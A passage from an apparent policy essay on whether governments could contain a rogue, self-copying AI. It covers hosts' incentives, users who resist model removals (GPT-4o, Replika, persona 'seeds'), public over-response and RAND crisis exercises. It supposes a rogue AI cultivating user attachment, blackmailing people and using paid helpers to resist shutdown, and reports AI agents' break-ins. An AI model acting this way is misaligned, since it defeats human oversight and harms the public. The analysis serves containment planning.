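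Cloud hosts have perhaps the worst incentives, since they earn money from any rogue AI that pays its bills. If each of the 100,000 suspended accounts in the earlier example would have brought in $300, the host would lose $30 million in fees. It would gain almost nothing from the harm averted, unless the law made it liable for damage done from its computers. But hosts don't always follow these incentives. Amazon reported the flaw that led the government to act against Fable 5, even though it sells access to Anthropic's models and is one of the company's largest investors.

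Open-weight publishers can't recall copies already downloaded, so an emergency shutdown would cost them little immediate revenue. They have more reason to fight laws that would limit future releases. For most customers, the loss is temporary if they can switch to another model. Those who can't, such as a company whose whole product depends on one AI, have much more reason to sue or complain.

Competitors could push in the opposite direction. They would gain customers if officials removed a rival's model, and a rogue AI population that sold cheap services would compete with every legitimate AI company. The rogue population would have no lawful owner to lobby for it, although its hosts and customers might. Companies could therefore have a commercial reason to support removing a rogue AI, or to exaggerate the danger from a lawful rival. But they may also fear that the government will remove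 their models next, which gives them a reason to oppose the removal power even when the target is a competitor.

### From the statute book to an emergency

Election spending is a poor measure of power. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), a tally of federal filings, found that outside groups spent $3.2 billion on decided general-election races, and only 44% of that money backed the winner. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races (69%), but donors often support candidates who are likely to win anyway.

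Lobbying over a bill lasts months, while officials might have only hours to decide whether to contain a rogue AI. A call from a chief executive to a minister costs almost nothing, so spending records would barely reflect such pressure. Anthropic had almost no time to lobby against the Fable 5 order, but the industry had 18 days to criticize the controls before the government lifted them. With a rogue AI, industry pressure may likewise be most dangerous after the first shutdown, when officials are already tempted to restore services.

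Lobbying before an emergency affects what officials can order during one. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to prepare to shut down a customer's machines, but SB 53 contains no such requirement. If a cloud company has never built a way to do this quickly, an official who resists all lobbying during the emergency may still be unable to stop the AI in time.

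## People who benefit from an AI and resist its removal

People who use a rogue AI, earn money from it or feel attached to it might resist its removal, as companies might. Nobody has yet observed this with an actual rogue AI. The closest evidence is about people who lost a lawful AI or app, and people who depended on criminals.

| Group | Likely response to containment | Closest observed case |
|---|---|---|
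| Customers who don't know the provider is an AI | Complain about the interruption | Victims of DNSChanger |
| Customers who know, and like its price or lack of restrictions | Look for a substitute, or sue | Users of Tornado Cash, which hides the source of cryptocurrency |
| Paid helpers | Conceal it | Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers |
| Emotionally attached users | Protest, and try to save a copy | Users of GPT-4o and Replika |
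| People who believe the AI has rights | Campaign for it, and help it spread | Users who spread AI personas |

Customers who don't know they are dealing with an AI would have little loyalty to it. Similarly, victims of the DNSChanger malware only needed a working internet connection, which the FBI's clean servers gave them.

Paid helpers have more to lose from an AI's removal, but also a good reason to keep quiet. Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops running at her Arizona home so that North Korean workers could pose as Americans and take remote jobs at more than 300 companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million. She pleaded guilty, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. People like her could keep a rogue AI's hardware running, but they would be unlikely to defend it in public.

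### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, though only for paying subscribers.

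Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the backlash over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. This result is tentative because only 31 posts described the change that way, but it suggests that users object to how a company removes a model as well as to losing it.

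OpenAI announced a second removal of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had become warmer and better at creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% would be roughly 800,000 people. The share was higher among paying subscribers, who were the only users who could choose the model.

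Far fewer people campaigned. The petition had 21,900 signatures when GovTech counted, less than 3% of those 800,000. Wu found 61,846 original #keep4o posts between August 2025 and March 2026, which attracted 58 million views but came from only 6,270 accounts. Users in China organised online, and some wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

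OpenAI did not reverse the February removal, even though posting peaked around then. In August it had taken the default model from everyone overnight, but by February most users had moved to something else. The number of people affected therefore seems to have mattered more than how intensely they protested. Restoring the model in August also cost OpenAI little and put nobody in obvious danger, so that reversal is weak evidence about what a government would do during a rogue AI incident.

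Some supporters want more than continued access to GPT-4o. Using an AI model, Wu classified 42% of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand as asking for GPT-4o to stay available, and 3.5% as asking for long-term preservation or independent use. These percentages are rough, because Wu had not yet checked this part of the classification against human judgement. The smaller group matters more for containment, because some of its members want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the files needed to run it, and nobody could recall them once they were published. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) makes this demand, and a campaigner repeated it in October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

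Developers could still use versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI is due to remove the model from that interface on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Containing a rogue AI would mean ending all such access.

### Replika users and the altered companion

Replika, a companion app, had about 2.5 million active users, roughly half of them in romantic relationships with their chatbot. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner then removed erotic role play worldwide, so the Italian order affected all users, as the Fable 5 order later did.

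De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023. After the update, posts rose from 93 a day to 374. The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and the number containing terms linked to poor mental health rose from 4 to 63. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version. Even if all 3,784 users had protested, they would have been about 0.15% of active users.

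In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On average, users rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 if the update made their companion cold. The rating fell to 39 if they could return to the old version, and it was 8 if nothing had changed and the scenario did not mention going back. Authorities couldn't let users return to a rogue AI, but they might be able to save users' conversations with it. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes grief among Replika users after a 2020 update erased their history with their chatbots. Some of what people mourn may therefore be separable from the AI. Authorities would have to check the saved conversations first, because they could contain instructions for recreating the AI.

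### Users who help AI personas spread

Some users have gone beyond protest and tried to preserve an AI character. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched Reddit and a few other sites for posts by people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These posts became common in April 2025. Some users published "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats. Others wrote "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail for another model to imitate. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked. Many users also campaigned for AI rights.

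Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand and did not count how many fitted the pattern. Two thousand accounts would be about 0.001% of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users Lopez cites, though searching a few websites would miss many cases.

A persona also falls far short of a rogue AI, because a spore is only text and does nothing without a model that a company or user is running. But the people who spread spores worked for an AI character without pay, and similar people might agree to host a copy of a rogue AI.

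Lopez compares the more harmful personas to parasites and thinks some of them may be pursuing their own goals. One commenter replied that the users could be altruists who wrongly believe a sentient being needs their help. If the commenter is right, evidence could change the users' minds, and Lopez reports that users often gave up after the AI told too blatant a lie. Activity declined noticeably from August 2025, which Lopez attributes to the first removal of GPT-4o. Removing an AI can provoke its supporters, but it may also stop the conversations that create new ones.

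A company can cause users to resist a model's removal without intending to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A rogue AI that understood this could deliberately encourage users to become attached to it.

### TikTok and 170 million users

GPT-4o had too few supporters to show what a very large group of users could achieve. TikTok had about 170 million American users in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business by 19 January 2025. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app.

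In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to telephone Congress to oppose a bill that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. Their calls overwhelmed many representatives' offices. A House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it by 352 to 65 six days later. Some politicians took the calls as proof that TikTok had the influence they feared. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the resulting law on 17 January 2025.

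TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025 and returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. After taking office on 20 January, he ordered a 75-day pause and extended it four times. The law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already under way. ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, so critics doubt that the law fully achieved its aim.

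Three influences pointed in the same direction after the shutdown:

- Users wanted the app back, and public support for a ban had fallen. Pew surveys put it at 50% in March 2023 and 34% two years later.
- Investors had billions of dollars at stake. Jeff Yass, whose firm owned a large share of ByteDance, is also a major Republican donor. Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, opposed a ban soon after meeting him in March 2024, but said Yass had not mentioned the app.
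- Trump had reasons of his own. He credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, and as president he could decline to enforce the law.

TikTok's users alone had failed to stop Congress, so the delays probably depended on a president who wanted to keep the app. India, by contrast, banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there, and did not reverse the decision. The ban followed a deadly border clash with China, which gave Indian politicians little reason to defend a Chinese app. A large user base therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a reprieve, but it gives a willing leader a popular reason to grant one.

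Unlike a rogue AI, TikTok could not copy itself onto other people's servers while officials negotiated.

### Neighbourhoods that shield criminals

Criminal groups sometimes provide services, such as settling disputes or preventing theft, and the people they serve may be reluctant to help the police. In a 2020 survey of 18 Latin American countries, about 14% of people said criminal groups kept order or reduced crime where they lived.

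The economist Christopher Blattman and colleagues interviewed leaders of 30 criminal groups in Medellín, Colombia. They concluded that gangs govern partly because doing so keeps the police away and wins residents' loyalty, which protects the gangs' other business, such as selling drugs. The researchers also worked with the city to improve public services in some neighbourhoods for about two years, and gang rule did not decline. Offering a rogue AI's customers a good lawful alternative may likewise not be enough to defeat it, because the AI can afford to serve them at a loss if they protect it from discovery.

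George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1994 that gangs avoid crimes that would turn their neighbours into informers, and that punishments residents consider unfair can reduce cooperation with the police. By the same logic, a rogue AI would be safest if it treated its customers well and defrauded strangers elsewhere. Suspending thousands of innocent customers could make other customers less willing to report the AI.

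People may also stay silent out of fear rather than loyalty, because gangs can beat or kill informers. Researchers find it hard to tell how much of a neighbourhood's silence comes from fear. A rogue AI could blackmail people, but it would have more trouble than a gang watching their homes. Its customers would also be scattered strangers, so they wouldn't have neighbours who would punish them for calling the police.

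### When nobody can bring the service back

GPT-4o, Replika and TikTok were lawful products, and each had an owner that could restore it, so protesters had an obvious target and a realistic chance of success. Users of a rogue AI would have no such owner to petition, and they could be prosecuted for defending it openly.

Tornado Cash is a closer match in this respect. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it after North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. Its central code runs on a public network, and nobody can change or delete it. Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because nobody owned that code. The Treasury lifted the ban the following March. A few customers who valued privacy had defended a program that nobody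 controlled, even though they knew criminals used it. But they needed a company's money, and the program only moved funds as instructed and had no aims of its own.

A rogue AI service might lose most of its customers once they learned it was stealing from them or hurting people. Users who were emotionally attached to the AI could be harder to persuade. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, had contributed to suicides or delusions, but supporters of GPT-4o kept campaigning to save it. Many of them had found the model helpful and may have doubted the accusations. Proof that a rogue AI had emptied their own bank accounts would probably be more persuasive.

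Hosting a rogue AI would take far fewer people than defending it politically. If one in a thousand of GPT-4o's roughly 800,000 remaining users had obtained a copy and run it in secret, there would have been 800 copies. Most home computers can't run the largest models, but some enthusiasts would rent or buy more powerful machines. Eight hundred people would hardly matter in a national election, but anyone trying to contain the AI would have to find every machine they were using.

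## Public fear of AI and the case for over-response

Few people are attached to an AI model, but many are afraid of AI, so governments might do too much about a rogue AI instead of too little. Such an AI would be new and easy for journalists to dramatise. After one attack with named victims, politicians might compete to look decisive, and frightened voters might judge each measure against the worst outcome they could imagine. A government could then close dozens of data centres over an incident it could have ended by suspending a few accounts. The order against Fable 5 may have been a mild case of such over-response.

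### Why fear could exceed the danger

In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic found that laypeople's fear of a hazard depends heavily on dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is greatest when a danger seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and the more of it a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate that hazard. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and a self-copying AI probably would too.

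Dread can also make people focus on how bad an outcome is and ignore how unlikely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. He drew on a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid various risks. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median was $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance, so making the shock 99 times less likely reduced the amount by less than a third.

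Other psychologists later argued that people find it hard to scale their answers to the probability of a shock because a shock has no obvious price, not because of emotion. But the end of civilisation has no obvious price either, so people might be just as insensitive to its probability.

Suspending the 100,000 cloud accounts in the example cost $200 million. If the probability of serious harm were 0.1% instead of 2%, suspending them would avert only $30 million in expected harm, and the company should leave them running. An official who reacted to 0.1% as strongly as to 2% would suspend them anyway, at a cost almost seven times the expected benefit.

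Timur Kuran and Sunstein described in 1999 how such a reaction can spread through a society, in a process they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so one vivid case makes a danger seem likely. People then talk about it, which makes it even easier to recall. Others join in because they assume that so many people can't be wrong, or because they fear that expressing doubt would make them look heartless. Kuran and Sunstein noted that campaigners and companies can start a cascade deliberately.

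One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. News coverage from 1978 led to the evacuation of hundreds of families and helped produce an expensive national clean-up law, although evidence of serious illness was weak. Later state research found somewhat more birth defects among the children of women who had lived there, so the alarm had some basis. A rumour like the one in November 2026, which blamed superintelligence for ordinary computer outages, could start a similar cascade about AI.

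The political scientist Moshe Maor has studied over-response by governments. In 2012 he defined policy over-reaction as policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, where both costs and benefits can be objective or merely perceived. If they are judged by perception, successful containment could count as over-reaction because nobody saw the harm it averted. Maor also argued that governments sometimes overreact on purpose, for instance to reassure a frightened public. His work explains how over-response happens, but it consists largely of concepts and case studies, so we can't use it to estimate how often to expect over-response.

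### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hardly changed public opinion on general questions about AI, which suggests that not every alarming incident starts a cascade. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public, 63% did.

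Two other pollsters asked about the pace of AI over a longer interval. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. In late September, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

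Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The follow-up, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the figure was 53% by 30 September.

Comparing polls that offer different answers can make it seem that the incidents reassured people. In early May, YouGov (2026) reported that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, but the three answers added up to 100%, with nobody unsure. A poll that also lets people say they don't know would show lower figures for the other answers, even if opinion were the same.

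Most of the rise in worry came years before the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was 52% again in late June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the past year, but it was already 40% in 2023. Comparing years also can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of worries about jobs.

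These averages hide a political divide. Between YouGov's polls of early June and late July, the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56%, while the share of Independents rose from 59% to 65%. The samples of each group are small, so part of that change is noise, but the longer trend is clearer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%. A cascade might therefore take hold in one party and provoke disbelief in the other.

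Fear of disaster may also have risen in September, when a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone and Amodei called for a slower pace. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

The summer's break-ins were a weak test of the over-response prediction, because they killed nobody and their victims were companies. In a discussion among pollsters published by The Argument, one speaker feared that only a crisis would bring the issue to public attention. Another pointed out that polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion, would hurt Republicans until the ruling was overturned. Today's polls may be just as poor at predicting public opinion after a rogue AI empties people's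 bank accounts.

### Concern is not consent to a shutdown

Someone who worries about AI doesn't necessarily think it matters more than other problems, and someone who wants strict rules might still refuse to give up the internet for a week. Polls measure some of these attitudes much better than others.

Polls show widespread concern about AI, but that concern is hard to interpret. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of them may think extinction is likely, while others may think it is unlikely but horrible. More specific questions about extinction give smaller numbers. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more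 data centers*). When YouGov asked people in several Western countries for the three likeliest causes of extinction, 9–16% included AI, while 53–65% chose nuclear war.

Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. None of these findings shows whether people neglect probability. A pollster could test this by telling one group that the chance of disaster is 1% and another that it is 20%, then comparing how drastic a response each group supports.

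An issue's priority is how much it matters relative to other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters told Fox News in May that federal action on AI rules was extremely or very urgent. About eight in ten respondents told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. Neither question made people choose between AI and other issues, such as the cost of living, so a voter could sincerely call AI rules urgent and still vote based on food prices.

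Large majorities support rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute polled them on 10 and 11 June, just before the government ordered restrictions on Fable 5.

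*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, in which people weighed several features of a policy at once. In December 2025, participants generally put safety before innovation. This preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky and unpredictable, which fits the idea that fear drives demand for control.

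But fear is only part of the explanation. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Engagious, found that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One of these policies was a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and people may regard an off switch as normal for any powerful machine.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. When Quinnipiac offered several speeds of development, 30% of people wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the US had to compete with China.

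Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported a poll for Politico from the same week, in which 48% of 2,064 adults favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written rules, and would ban superintelligence. A politician could cite either 30% or two-thirds as the public's support for a halt.

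Even a complete pause in development would leave people with the AI they already use. Some pollsters do mention a risk to the country. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that American voters preferred safety rules even if the country risked losing its lead. But no pollster seems to have asked whether people would support an emergency shutdown that disrupted their own lives in a specific way, such as by stopping card payments for three days.

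That omission matters because half of the Americans in the October poll called AI good for them personally. Support for other causes has fallen sharply once pollsters named a price. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll on climate change, 57% would pay an extra $1 a month for electricity, but fewer than a third would pay $40. The AI surveys suggest that voters would welcome rules and off switches before an emergency, but they don't show how long voters would tolerate an actual shutdown.

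### Roads, reactors and a flu that never came

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 350 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2001, and about 1,500 over a year. By comparison, 246 passengers and crew died on the four hijacked aircraft. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon later adjusted for weather and other conditions and estimated a total as high as 2,300.

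About 42,000 people died on American roads each year, so 1,500 extra deaths would be an increase of under 4%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Another team found the increase concentrated in the north-east and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 that driving had increased most in states that were near New York or had many highways, and that deaths had risen along with driving.

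Those drivers were reacting without any government order. But Blalock and colleagues also found that new baggage checks reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and they estimated that the resulting extra driving killed 129 people in one quarter of 2002. That figure alone doesn't show that the checks were an over-response, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevented.

Germany's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear accident is closer to a shutdown of AI infrastructure. In 2011 the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, and the last three closed in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how the grid would have run without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 draft they put the cost at $12 billion a year, most of it from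 about 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution. The 2022 published version gave a lower range of €3–8 billion a year.

Defenders of the closures can object that fear of Fukushima was only part of the cause. Germany had already decided on a phase-out around 2000, and the government had postponed it only months before the accident. The estimate also depends on how many deaths a given amount of soot causes, and the harm shrinks as wind and solar power replace coal. Even so, the people who died because a reactor closed are as hard to identify as the patients a missing drug would have saved. A shutdown of AI services could harm people who are just as hard to identify, for example if hospitals diagnosed diseases a little later.

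In the third case, the feared disaster never happened. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and infected others there. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided about $135 million. The virus never spread beyond the base, but clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people starting in October. The government stopped in December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all, and around 30 people died.

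The decision to prepare for the campaign was defensible, even though the campaign looks foolish in retrospect. Experts later said they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed roughly 70,000 Americans. If the chance of another like it was 2%, and vaccination would have prevented half of the deaths, the expected number of lives saved was about 700. That is far more than were lost because of the campaign, and nobody had foreseen the paralysis.

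By October, however, months had passed without an outbreak anywhere else, so the danger was much smaller than it had seemed in March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it in a single step, and for setting no point at which to reconsider. David Sencer, who had led the Centers for Disease Control, still argued 30 years later that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. For rogue AI, the equivalent of making the vaccine without using it would be to build the means to shut down a computing cluster and decide in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown.

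### Neglect first, excess later

The two predictions are compatible, because the same officials could do too little before a disaster and too much after it. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the company built no defences against one that high. Three years later a wave of roughly that height hit the plant, and Germany, which faces no comparable tsunamis, began closing its own reactors.

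Psychologists have found a possible reason for this pattern. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn the odds of a gamble by trying it repeatedly tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, often because they have never seen one. People who read a description of the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. Years without a rogue AI would resemble learning by experience, and the weeks of news reports after an attack would resemble reading a description. The effect of a disaster also fades. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of American households with flood insurance rose by about 9% after a flood, then returned to its old level over roughly nine years.

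Suppose an official gives visible losses four times the weight of hypothetical harm. Suspending the 100,000 accounts would cost $200 million and avert an expected $600 million of damage, but she refuses, and the country forgoes a net gain of $400 million. The AI spreads until containment would cost $800 million and still avert only $600 million. Then it attacks a town, and with the victims on television she gives the harm twice the weight of the cost. She now orders the shutdown, at a net loss of $200 million. Her second mistake adds to the first, and together they cost the country $600 million.

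A stronger response after an attack isn't always excessive, though. An attack is evidence that the danger is real, so officials should raise their estimate of its probability, perhaps enough to justify the $800 million. To tell learning from panic, investigators would have to ask whether officials had changed their estimates by a reasonable amount and whether a cheaper measure would have worked.

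Societies may tend to under-respond to a rogue AI until the public can see its victims, and to over-respond after that. The length of the early period would be crucial, because that is when containment is easiest. An AI that quickly hurt people would provoke a strong response while it was still small, but one that stayed quiet or made itself useful could become entrenched before that response came.

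The mistakes could also come in the opposite order. Sencer lost his job soon after the vaccination campaign ended. An official who had seen a colleague fired for shutting down a harmless AI would have good reason to wait for more evidence before shutting down the next one, even if it was dangerous.

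## Crisis exercises and expert judgement

No government has publicly reported shutting down infrastructure to stop a rogue AI, so the closest evidence of how officials would decide comes from exercises in which people play those officials. The research organisation RAND ran one such exercise four times in 2025. A few experts have also published judgements about which measures would work and whether anyone would take them.

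### Four meetings about the same attack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the Robot Insurgency exercise. In each run, 11 to 14 people met for two hours as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official among its 12 members, and the fourth was all officials.

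In the first turn, an unknown attacker has taken over driverless cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. All four groups spent time discussing who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on it. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought the US could hardly respond forcefully to China while also seeking its help.

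In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups now wanted to attack the AI and considered international cooperation vital, including with China.

This suggests a cause of delay unrelated to sympathy for bystanders. Officials who don't know who attacked them may hold back because the wrong response could start a war. The exercise removed that doubt after a week, which may be optimistic. In July 2026, OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and a government would find it harder to trace agents that nobody admitted to owning.

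### What participants wanted to shut down

| Measure | Participants' view | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating data centres that may be compromised | Worth doing whoever the attacker was | Little |
| Shutting down infected robots, vehicles and control systems | All four groups wanted it | The government's limited ability to do it, and its dependence on the companies involved |
| Shutting down all such systems at once | All four groups questioned it | Doubt that the US could carry it out |
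| Electromagnetic pulse weapons | Came up as the most severe way to attack the AI | Uncertainty about how best to attack it |
| Asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines | Divided the two groups that discussed the public's role | Fear of losing machines needed for the recovery |

The participants worried more about their ability to carry out a shutdown than about whether to order one. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects and asked for estimates of those effects. Officials would want such estimates whether they gave visible losses too much weight or weighed everything fairly.

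Fear of further attacks pushed participants towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. This seems to count against the pessimistic argument, but the scenario starts with 26 deaths, so it can't show what officials would do about an AI that hasn't visibly hurt anyone. It also presents shutting down digital systems as an option, so nobody had to come up with the idea.

A more basic problem is that the participants had nothing at stake. An official who really cut off a region's network would soon get calls from its hospitals, but the participants faced no such calls and no election. They probably accepted disruption more easily than they would in office. But the deaths they were trying to prevent were fictional too, so we can't use the exercise to measure how much more weight officials give to visible losses.

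A role-play can show which measures experienced people think of and what they want to know before choosing. Smith and colleagues claim little more than that, and use games to explore problems that nobody yet understands well. They don't report how many participants would have authorised each measure.

### When the remedy might be worse

RAND's participants had good reason to be unsure about the most drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three measures that the US might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. All three are meant for an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or soon will.

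An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons could damage the electronics that the AI runs on, but its effect on computers is highly uncertain, partly because buildings shield the equipment inside them. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war.

A global internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, yet data could probably still travel by other routes. Even a complete shutdown would only keep the AI from spreading.

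The third option is specialised AI that would either use up the rogue AI's computing power or hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work and would do less damage, but it is still speculative. The hunting program could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

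As with the suspended accounts, an official would be right to refuse a measure that prevents too little of the harm. A shutdown that weakens the defenders more than the AI could even increase the harm, and then no level of danger would justify it.

Vermeer's analysis supports one part of the pessimistic argument, that there may be no acceptable way to remove a rogue AI once it has spread worldwide. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his paper offers little evidence on whether officials could stop an AI before it spreads that far. He concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis, because that might make coordinated local action possible.

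Vermeer describes his analysis as preliminary. The experts in this field are also a small, connected group. Vermeer co-wrote the report on the RAND exercise, and Gruetzemacher was one of his paper's two peer reviewers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

### Would anyone act against a quiet AI?

The RAND scenario and Vermeer's paper both assume an AI that is obviously dangerous. A 2024 debate on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, also covered AIs that might do little visible harm. It began with Segerie's essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), which warned that the world was approaching a point of no return. Segerie thought society might stop early, clumsy versions of self-replicating AI if they caused enough disruption, but he was very unsure how strongly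 society would react.

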